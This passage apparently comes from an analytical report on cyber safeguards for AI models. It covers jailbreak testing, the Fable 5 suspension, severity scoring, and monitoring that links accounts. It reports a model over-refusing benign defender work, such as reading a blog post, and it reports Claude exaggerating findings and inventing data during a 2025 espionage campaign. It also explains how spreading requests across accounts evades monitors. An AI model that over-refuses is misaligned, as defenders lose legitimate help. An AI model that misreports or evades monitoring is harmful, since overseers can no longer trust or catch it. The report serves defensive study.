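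### Blocked defenders and the "safety penalty"

Security researchers complained within a day of Fable 5's release. *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's security research team, who said the model rejected anything even loosely related to cyber, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, who works at an AI security start-up, found that asking for secure code was enough to get the weaker model. Both tasks count as benign use under Anthropic's own categories.

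Suiche suspected that the system simply reacted to keywords. The design Anthropic describes is not a plain keyword list, but a probe can behave like one. According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, the probe passes any traffic it flags as cyber-related to the second classifier. That classifier separates attack from defence, and at launch Anthropic had set it to err on the side of blocking. The complaints are anecdotes from the first day, before the September changes, so they can't show how often such blocks happened.

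Bianco (2026) builds a broader argument from these complaints in *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco. The "safety penalty" is the work that defenders lose when a model refuses them. Each refusal sends an analyst back to doing the job by hand, which does the most harm during an attack, when time is shortest. Bianco's main example is Hugging Face, which had to switch to an open-weight model to investigate its July break-in, a change few organisations could have made at short notice.

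Bianco argues that refusals don't hinder attackers in the same way, because they can choose an open-weight model with few restrictions. A few months earlier, the leading closed models reasoned so much better than open-weight ones that defenders could tolerate the refusals. Since then, open-weight models have closed most of the gap, while the restrictions on closed models have tightened. Bianco advises security teams to record how often their models refuse requests and to keep an alternative ready.

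Bianco's argument is persuasive for work that an open-weight model does well, such as analysing malware, because blocking those requests delays defenders and barely hinders attackers. It is weaker where the closed model is clearly ahead, because attackers who have to use a worse model fail more often and miss more flaws. Bianco also gives no figures for how often refusals delay security teams or for how long.

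Anthropic replies that strict classifiers allowed it to release the model sooner. It said at launch that it had deliberately made them stricter than ideal and would reduce false positives later. A developer can loosen a classifier within weeks but can't take back an exploit that an attacker has already used. Despite his complaint, Suiche agreed that it is better to catch too many people at first and relax the limits over time.

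This is a good reason to start strict, but the developer can only partly undo the harm that blocks do to defenders. A programmer who gets a weaker answer can try again after the next update, but that update comes too late for a security team that lost hours during a break-in or a company whose flaw an attacker found first. The case for strictness is therefore strongest for prohibited use and exploit writing, where the new model helps attackers most, and weakest for log analysis, malware analysis and incident response. Anthropic's September changes went in this direction, reducing blocks on defensive work while keeping those on exploits.

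## How red teams test and score these defences

Red teams try to find failures in a model's defences before real attackers do. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes this from benchmark testing because red teamers, usually human experts, respond to what the model does and focus on getting past its defences. Results from 2026 vary widely. The UK's AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of work, while participants in a bug bounty found none for Claude Fable 5 in over 1,000 hours. Soon after Fable 5's release, however, a report of a much narrower bypass led the US government to restrict the model.

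### What testers measure

The simplest measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get harmful help. Developers often report the opposite, the share that the model resists. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack success rate therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, almost fivefold.

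The choice of prompts may exaggerate this improvement. In Astra's system card, OpenAI describes a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models, so the earlier models were bound to do badly on it. To check that Astra had not just learned to resist one attacker's style, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model not used for training. The card's tests ran without the classifiers that protect the public version, so they measure only the model's own refusals.

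A success rate also depends on how much effort goes into each attempt. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, for example, gives the chance that a single attempt will break a model's defences. For chemical weapons, that chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. But a determined attacker can try many times and learn from each failure, so testers also record how many hours an expert needs to get the first harmful answer.

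The time needed to jailbreak a model can differ greatly between subjects. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, reports that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. The talk attributes the difference to companies' investment in protecting a few subjects. A long jailbreak time for biology is therefore weak evidence that the same model is well protected against cyber misuse.

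Testers can also express an attacker's effort as a dollar cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also from FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak a model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests.

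None of these figures measures how much an attacker gains from a successful jailbreak. To judge that, testers need to know how many different harmful tasks the jailbreak unblocks and how good the answers are. If a jailbroken model lists ten possible flaws in a program and only one is real, the attacker still needs the skill to pick it out.

A low success rate can also hide a serious failure. Suppose red teamers try 1,000 techniques once each, and only one of them ever works, but it works every time. The measured success rate is 0.1%, but an attacker who learns that technique will always succeed.

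### Why universal jailbreaks matter most

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unblock. A minor jailbreak unblocks only requests that are probably harmless but fall within the classifiers' safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of them.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains why the company focuses on universal jailbreaks in cyber. Substantial help with an attack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, as the model tries something, reads the result and tries again. If every turn needs its own jailbreak, the model performs worse and, according to OpenAI, the attacker's cost rises exponentially.

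Whether an attacker's effort rises exponentially with the length of the attack depends on what happens after a block. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack takes 50 turns and that a narrow technique gets each turn past the defences 90% of the time. The chance of getting all 50 turns through in a row is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If each block forces the attacker to start again, the attack takes about 1,930 turns on average. If the attacker can retry the blocked turn, it takes about 56. OpenAI's argument is therefore strongest when a block ends the session or makes the attacker lose the account. A reliable universal jailbreak avoids the blocks in either case, and once one person has found it, others can reuse it.

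A narrow jailbreak can still do great harm if it yields one sufficiently valuable answer, such as an exploit for an unknown flaw in software that millions of companies run. OpenAI seems to have given this risk more weight as its models improved. For GPT-5.6, it was "comparatively less concerned" with jailbreaks that work for one task. GPT-6 Astra can develop such exploits with much less guidance. For that model, OpenAI still prioritises reusable attacks but also tracks narrow failures that would enable an important step towards severe harm.

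### What it means to find nothing

Before Fable 5's launch, participants in a bug bounty, a programme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws, spent over 1,000 hours looking for ways past the model's defences. As of June 30, 2026, three weeks after the launch, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for the model.

This result limits how easy such a jailbreak can be to find, but it can't show that none exists. Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of finding none in *T* hours is then

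P(none in *T* hours) = e^(−λ*T*)

If testers discover universal jailbreaks at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of finding none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). That chance falls to 5% when λ ≈ 3/*T*. Finding none in 1,000 hours of testing Fable 5 therefore puts the 95% upper confidence limit at 0.003 discoveries per hour, or about one every 330 hours. The true rate could be anywhere below that limit, such as one every 400 hours, or even zero.

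A discovery rate that sounds low can still be too high for a public model. If 200 attackers each spent five hours a week trying to jailbreak it, for a total of 1,000 hours, they would find about three universal jailbreaks a week at the highest rate consistent with the bounty results. To lower that upper limit to one discovery per 3,300 hours, testers would have to search ten times as long and still find nothing.

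The calculation also assumes that every hour of searching is equally productive. People who share ideas try many of the same attacks, so 1,000 hours from one group may equal far fewer independent hours. Criminals may be less skilled than bounty participants, or more patient. The limit applies only to the defences and known techniques at the time of the test.

Automated search can greatly increase the effort that goes into red teaming. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search for universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. It found some, used them to improve its defences, and planned to keep the search running after release. Chip hours can't be converted into hours of expert work, however, because a machine can spend thousands of hours on variations of an idea that a person would drop after one try.

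### Government tests in 2026

AISI's test of GPT-5.5 gives the clearest public result from a government. AISI developed a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, including tasks in which the model worked as an agent over several steps. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also describes the jailbreak as covering all the requests OpenAI provided. "Universal" therefore refers to OpenAI's list, though the technique would probably work on many other requests too. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the jailbreak took six hours to develop. OpenAI then updated its defences several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

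In the US, CAISI tested Fable 5's defences in June. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed the defences were "extraordinarily strong", but doesn't give the hours spent testing, the success rates or a list of tasks, so readers can't compare this verdict with AISI's result.

| Model | Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | AISI | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak for cyber |
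| Claude Fable 5 | Bug bounty participants | Over 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Claude Fable 5 | CAISI | Not stated by Anthropic | "Extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | FAR.AI | Not comparable with hours | Held |
| Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | FAR.AI | Under $300 each | Reliable jailbreaks |

The increase from six hours to more than 1,000 is very unlikely to be luck. If universal jailbreaks were equally easy to find for both models, the chance that the only discovery in 1,006 hours would fall within the six spent on GPT-5.5 is about 0.6%. But the testers were different people, and AISI's specialists may be much better at finding jailbreaks than the average bounty participant. The six-hour figure is also very rough because it comes from a single discovery. Assuming a constant rate of discovery, it is compatible with a true average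 anywhere between about 1.6 and 237 hours.

Results for two models from different companies don't establish a trend. OpenAI's own figures suggest that its defences improved between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's test a few months after GPT-5.5 had failed AISI's. The leading developers' defences are therefore probably getting harder to break, but FAR.AI's other two results show that this was not true of the whole industry in July 2026. To measure a trend in the hours needed to break a model's defences, the same team would have to test successive models on the same tasks and publish the hours it spent even when it found nothing.

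### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to bypass Fable 5's classifiers. They used it to get the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. When the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls on both models on June 12.

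The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. The ban covered Anthropic staff who were not US citizens, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's summary for clients, calls the order an escalation in US use of export controls to restrict access to AI models.

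Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained the stricter classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. On June 26, the government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Fable's Return and Fallout* quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the negotiations. CAISI reviewed the defences, the government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

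Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor because it only unblocked routine defensive work within the safety margin. The company gave the same tasks to weaker models, and several, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

The government's reported concern was broader. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Commerce directive* relays an Axios report that officials worried about a jailbreak that bypassed the cyber, chemistry and biology classifiers. This is a second-hand account from the first days, and Anthropic's later description of the Amazon report does not mention chemistry or biology.

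The public evidence supports Anthropic's position on what the researchers obtained. If eight weaker models can produce a piece of code, an attacker gains nothing by getting it from Fable 5. But this doesn't establish how much more the technique could have unblocked, because a bypass first found on an easy task may work just as well on a hard one. To rule that out, testers would have to try the technique on tasks that only Mythos 5 can do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but its account does not describe such a test.

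According to Anthropic, CAISI's verdict covered both the original and the new defences, so the government had suspended a model whose defences its own testers later judged very strong. Anthropic blames this on the lack of an agreed way to rate jailbreaks, which leaves developers unsure what to fix first and governments unsure when to act.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Raters score a jailbreak on four axes: capability gain and breadth, which describe what the attacker gets, and ease of weaponization and discoverability, which describe how soon the jailbreak could become a practical problem.

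| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | On how many targets or kinds of attack does it work? | A single flaw | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work is it to turn the known technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
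| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking and ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models, so a technique can be very hard to use and still greatly help an expert hacker.

The raters add up the four scores and convert the total into a level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, the rating is CJS-0, whatever the other scores would be.

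Raters may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has no quick fix, becomes worse in combination with another open problem, or produces a single output that is severe enough by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to start deploying mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity.

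Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, which is logging software built into a vast number of programs. The flaw became public in December 2021. In the example, someone jailbreaks a model just before then and gets it to find the flaw. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have done so, which makes the capability gain substantial, so the raters go on to score the other axes and arrive at a serious level. They could also raise that level, since this kind of output can justify an increase.

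If someone jailbreaks a model today and gets the same answer, the jailbreak rates CJS-0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero. Only the tools available to the attacker have changed. Scale AI's uplift score does not adjust for existing tools.

By the same reasoning, the bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension would rate CJS-0 or close to it, provided that Anthropic's comparison captures everything the technique could do. The rating would depend almost entirely on that comparison, and the draft leaves room for argument about which baseline to use. The draft counts "comparable publicly deployed resources" among the attacker's existing tools. If that includes other companies' models with weak defences, one developer's failure lowers the rating of the next developer's, even though attackers now have two models to choose from.

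Adding the scores creates another difficulty. Suppose that all four axes run from 0 to 4, as capability gain does, and take two invented jailbreaks:

| | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponization | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public trick that helps a little | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Secret technique that gives experts major help | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

The public trick gets the higher total, although the secret technique would do far more damage if it leaked. A developer might reasonably deal with the public trick first, because people are probably using it already. But a government deciding whether to suspend a model would want to know about the secret technique. Raters could raise the secret technique's level, but the result would then depend on their judgement instead of the formula.

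Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws lessons from software security, which has faced a similar problem for two decades. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates how severe a software flaw is. Security teams found that severity alone was a poor guide to what to fix first, so they now also use EPSS, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, and SSVC, which helps an organisation decide how urgently to respond. A jailbreak scale could similarly give separate scores for how much an attacker gains and how likely the jailbreak is to be used.

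### Who should set the scale

Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive use of the Mythos models. These companies know best how jailbreaks work on their systems. They also have a strong interest in low ratings, since a high one could delay a release or lead to another suspension.

Outside testers already complain about this conflict of interest. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by FAR.AI's head, Gleave, and co-authors, reports that developers listen to their findings but dispute how severe they are, decide alone when to update their defences and don't guarantee that they will act. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. FAR.AI sells no models, but it tests them for many developers, so it too has a stake in how disclosure works.

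*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposed a neutral centre that would pass standard reports to every company a flaw affects. Longpre and Appel found that many researchers do not report the flaws they find, or report them to only one developer, partly because they lack legal protection. The centre would suit jailbreaks well, because a technique that works on one company's model may work on others.

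The most important development since July is the Frontier Model Forum's own rating system, proposed in November 2026 and modelled on CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). An industry body is better placed than a single company to run a standard, but the Forum's members are the developers whose defences the system would rate.

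Governments have so far concentrated on what models can do. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that in August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking ability. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), published in December, calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also calls on governments to set robustness standards, drawing on industry practice but keeping authority over the requirements.

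Developers could reasonably write most of the criteria, since the four axes are fairly uncontroversial. An independent rater would be most useful for capability gain, which can reduce a rating to zero and which Anthropic measured for itself in June. CAISI or AISI could measure it if they had the jailbreak, the guarded model and a version without its defences. Anthropic has promised the US government early access to its most advanced models and their defences, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. That would cover much of what is needed for the test.

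## Monitoring use and closing accounts

Offline monitoring analyses stored records of use across many requests or accounts. It can reveal misuse that is not evident from any single request, and it lets a developer close the accounts involved and warn the victims. In September 2025, Anthropic uncovered an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, and the attackers had broken into a handful of them. Cases like this show that developers find serious misuse, but no developer seems to have published how much misuse it misses.

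### Why single requests reveal too little

Most steps of an attack look like ordinary technical work on their own, and real-time classifiers check only one request or, at most, one conversation. If an attacker spreads the steps over several conversations or accounts, no single check covers the whole attack.

Many weak pieces of evidence can still add up to a strong case. Suppose that each request in a job is *r* times as likely to come from an attacker as from a legitimate user, and that the requests are independent. After *n* requests,

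odds of an attacker = odds before × *r*ⁿ

Suppose, for illustration, that one user in 10,000 is an attacker and *r* is 2. After one request, the chance that the user is an attacker is 0.02%, far too low to justify a block. After ten requests it is about 9%, and after fifteen it is 77%. But if the attacker splits the fifteen requests equally among five accounts, and the monitor treats each account separately, the chance it calculates for each account never exceeds 0.08%.

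In practice, evidence builds up more slowly than this because the requests aren't independent. A penetration tester who makes one will often make the others too.

### From stored sessions to a closed account

A developer can't read millions of sessions, so it has to condense them first. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) describes how Anthropic monitors the use of Claude's ability to operate a computer. A model summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries, which gives reviewers an overview of how people are using the system. Sumers and colleagues call this early research.

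Investigators also need to know which accounts to examine first. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes Anthropic's risk score, which runs from 0 to 100 and adds up three components: the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Anthropic adds the components because multiplying them would hide some dangerous accounts. For example, someone who has built working malware but has no known victim might score zero for impact, which would make the whole score zero.

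Guru and colleagues applied the score to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The number of attack techniques an account used was only weakly related to its risk (a correlation of 0.27), so counting techniques is a poor way to find the most dangerous users. Use of the model inside a network that the attacker had already entered was a better sign. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move between machines had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832, though part of this difference arises because the scoring gives such activities more weight.

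Human investigators then check the most serious cases and look for other accounts that belong to the same group. If the evidence is weak, the developer can take a milder step than a ban. Anthropic, for example, can disable the computer-use tool for accounts that show signs of misuse. In serious cases it bans the accounts, notifies victims and shares information with the authorities.

Providers can notify victims as well as block accounts. The stored sessions may show which organisations an attacker entered and what was taken, and a victim who learns this can shut the attacker out even if the attacker has switched to another model.

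### Monitors that read a whole session

Researchers have begun to measure how much a monitor gains from reading a whole session. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 simulated transcripts. In one part of the test, a user split a harmful task into 3 to 13 harmless-looking requests. The tasks covered many kinds of harm, not only hacking.

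At each step, most of the monitors gave the session a suspicion score from 1 to 10 and raised an alarm when it reached a threshold. Pramod and colleagues allowed false alarms on at most 10% of harmless sessions. They also checked whether the first alarm came at a useful time, between the agent's first harmful step and the moment it carried out the user's overall goal. These are the results for four set-ups that used the same small language model, Gemma 4, as the monitor:

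| What the monitor reads and judges | Harmful sessions flagged | First alarm at a useful time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole conversation so far, judged by its overall intent | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The whole conversation so far, judged by the agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Passages that a first model picks out from the conversation | 93.2% | 49.5% |

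Reading the whole conversation cut the share of missed sessions from 21.6% to about 5%. The timing was much worse, mainly because the monitors raised the alarm too early, often at preparatory steps that were harmless in themselves. The timing figures are also somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best threshold after seeing the results. Setting the threshold beforehand lowered the figures by about 12 points on average.

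Early alarms are a serious problem for a system that blocks users automatically, but less so for offline monitoring, where an investigator can read the rest of the session. Another error in the study also matters less offline. Most of the monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28–48% of the sessions in which it refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms because the agent did no harm, but an investigator might well want to know that someone had made the request.

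The more serious obstacle is the number of false alarms. If a service has a million harmless sessions a day and flags 10% of them, reviewing each flagged session for five minutes will take over 8,000 hours a day. A monitor like this could therefore only be the first stage of a longer process.

Rereading also takes a lot of computation. In a session of 100 messages with 500 tokens each, a monitor that reads every message once processes 50,000 tokens. One that rereads the whole conversation after every message processes about 2.5 million, unless it can reuse its earlier work. Probes avoid most of this extra computation. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that carries information forward through a session. It detected 93.1% of harmful segments, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor, and reduced the service's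 output by only 0.6%.

Pramod and colleagues used one model to write all the agents' messages and simulate the tools' output. They caution that good results on their test don't show how a monitor would perform against someone trying to evade it.

### Monitors that link accounts

A monitor that checks each account separately can miss an attack spread across several accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) simulated such attacks and found that a standard monitor caught them only a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack. They then built a monitor that combines evidence across accounts as requests arrive.

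The new monitor first gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. It also converts the session so far into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. It then compares this embedding, *e*, with the centres *c*ⱼ of existing groups of related sessions and chooses the closest group:

*j** = the group *j* with the largest value of *e* · *c*ⱼ

If no group is close enough, the monitor starts a new one. It keeps the most suspicious sessions in each group, and when their highest scores add up to more than a threshold, a language model reads those sessions together and decides whether they form an attack. Suppose the monitor adds the five highest scores and the threshold is 2. Five accounts that each score 0.45 would look unremarkable alone, but together they reach 2.25 and trigger a review.

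With 100,000 stored sessions in 1,000 groups, checking a new request against the group centres takes 1,000 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair of sessions takes about 5 billion. Pairwise comparison is too slow for live traffic, but an offline system could run it periodically.

Brown and colleagues hid the simulated campaigns in ordinary traffic and measured how many the monitors caught:

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
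|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Linking accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Linking accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Linking accounts helped the monitor catch campaigns up to 31% earlier. About 99% of requests had almost no extra delay, because the language model reviewed so few groups. The monitor also caught repeated jailbreak attempts, since people tend to reuse variations of the same technique across accounts.

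These results probably overstate what the monitor would achieve on a real service, where attackers are much rarer than one conversation in a hundred. Brown and colleagues found that the monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. Even a 1.47% refusal rate would block many legitimate users, so a developer would do better to use such a monitor to choose accounts for investigation than to block users automatically. Six testers with full knowledge of the defence attacked it for two months and exposed two weaknesses. The researchers reduced both, but a determined attacker can still hide some evidence.

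### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of offline monitoring. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

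At its peak, the group made thousands of requests, at a rate of several operations per second, faster than a person could type. Each task looked legitimate on its own, but according to Anthropic, the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Investigators spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as they found them, and informing victims and authorities.

Banning each account as soon as investigators find it limits further harm, but it also warns the attackers that someone has noticed them. Waiting until investigators have found every account might end the campaign more completely, but it lets the attackers keep harming organisations in the meantime.

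Anthropic's report gives no start date for the campaign, so nobody outside the company can tell how long the group operated before detection. The omission is serious because this delay largely determines how much harm monitoring can prevent. In one of the report's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a flaw, exploit it and explore the network behind it. A monitor that takes a day to raise an alarm would be too late to protect that victim but could still protect later ones.

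Anthropic estimates from the speed, volume and pattern of requests that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. Its report contains no logs or technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that other security teams could use to check this estimate. The report also doesn't include the evidence for attributing the campaign to the Chinese state. Both the estimate and the attribution therefore warrant some caution, although the company had direct access to the sessions.

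Even if the estimate is right, it measures how the work was divided between Claude and the operators, not how much more the group could do with Claude. The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools, and a well-funded state could have hired more people to run them. Claude probably let the group work faster and attack more targets at once. But it also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data, including passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. This reduced the gain, though nobody has measured by how much.

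GTG-1002 later received the maximum score of 100 on Anthropic's risk scale. It used 30 techniques, more than the median of 16, but some low-risk accounts used at least as many. Guru and colleagues attribute the score to how the group connected the techniques into a largely autonomous operation, which a monitor can recognise only by looking at many requests together.

### Cases from 2026 and the problem of stolen keys

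Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It reports that the largely autonomous way of working seen in GTG-1002 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. The cyber cases include:

| Group, as Anthropic describes it | Targets | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state espionage | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Stolen mail from at least eight organisations, and over 300,000 national identity records |
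| Chinese-speaking espionage group | About 50 organisations | Personal data from an education company and a government agency |
| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Several companies and their customers | Over a terabyte of data from one technology provider, and data on about 200 customers of another |
| Russian-speaking criminals | About 30 AI companies in four days, besides earlier victims | Stolen keys for several AI services |
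| One French-speaking activist | Political parties, media and think tanks | About 140,000 records, including people's political opinions |

Several of these attackers used stolen API keys, the secret codes that give a customer's software access to a model. A stolen key makes an attacker's requests look like the customer's, and the customer pays for them. One of the criminal groups used a victim's key for about three weeks, and the activist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys.

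Stolen keys weaken bans as well as detection. Closing the account would cut off an innocent customer, but if the provider cancels only the key, the attacker can use another. Vetting customers doesn't help much either, because the key's owner may have passed every check. Monitoring can still detect a sudden change in an account's activity, such as a retailer's customer-service software starting to test other companies' networks.

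Attackers can also move faster than investigators. In one ShinyHunters operation, the attackers went from a single stolen code to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

Brown and colleagues point out that misuse spread over many sessions or accounts featured prominently in OpenAI's and Google's threat reports from late 2025, as it did in Anthropic's. Because three developers reported the same pattern, the problem is unlikely to be limited to Claude.

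### How much misuse goes undetected

Threat reports establish that certain kinds of misuse happen, and sometimes how much harm they do, but not how common misuse is or what share of it the developer catches. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. The 832 accounts in the risk study were a subset of those banned, chosen because investigators had enough detail about them.

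Trends in the reports are hard to interpret for the same reason. Between the first and second halves of the study, the share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5% to 56.1%. Guru and colleagues believe that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

Maier (2026), in *AI in the Crosshairs*, also raises the concern that Anthropic is reporting on its own product. In the September report, Anthropic emphasises that it found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or the Mythos models, which have stronger mitigations. This is weak evidence that those mitigations work, because Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two of the nine months covered, and a campaign that evaded the monitoring would not appear in the report.

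A developer could estimate how much it misses by comparing two independent ways of finding misuse. If the first finds *a* campaigns, the second finds *b*, and *m* campaigns appear on both lists, the total is roughly

N = *a* × *b* / *m*

Suppose that automated monitoring finds 80 campaigns, that victims, police and other companies report 50, and that 20 appear on both lists. The estimated total would be about 200, and the two lists together contain 110 different campaigns, so about 90 would have gone unnoticed. These estimates are probably too low, because the stealthiest campaigns are likely to escape both methods. Developers could also hire testers to run harmless simulated campaigns from ordinary accounts and count how many the monitoring team finds.

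### Customers whose data the developer does not keep

Offline monitoring depends on stored conversations, but many business customers don't want the developer to store theirs. Banks, hospitals and law firms handle information that they may not be allowed to share. Under an arrangement called zero data retention, the developer processes each request, runs its automatic checks and then discards the text. The checks can still block a plainly harmful request, but the developer has no stored text to compare across sessions.

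To allow monitoring, Anthropic initially required organisations with zero data retention to accept 30 days of storage if they wanted to use its most capable models. The rule took effect on June 9, 2026, the day Anthropic released Fable 5. Consumers saw no change, because the company already stored their conversations. Anthropic said it would not train models on business customers' data without permission, but many customers, especially in regulated industries, still found the rule difficult to accept.

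Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) announced a compromise the company had designed with more than 100 customers. Conversations can stay in the customer's cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys, while automated systems analyse a rolling window of them for serious misuse and signs of stolen passwords or keys. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention, so for some months Anthropic gave up much of the monitoring it had considered necessary in June.

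*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a monitoring system that entered public beta in November. When the system detects a possible threat, it creates a "Safety Case", an alert that contains neither the prompts nor the model's answers. The customer's security team collects the alert and investigates. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read the conversations. For customers who reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, the cloud provider runs the monitoring itself.

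This arrangement suits cases of stolen keys because the customer is a victim and has a strong reason to act. However, customers now have to staff the queue of alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. A company without a night shift may not see an alert until the next morning, hours after an attacker has finished.

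Alerting the customer works much less well when the customer is the attacker, because the alert then goes to the attacker. Anthropic's announcement describes alerts to the customer and mentions none to Anthropic. Checking who customers are before they get access can reduce this risk, but a dishonest employee on the security team would still be a problem.

### What OpenAI changed in August 2026

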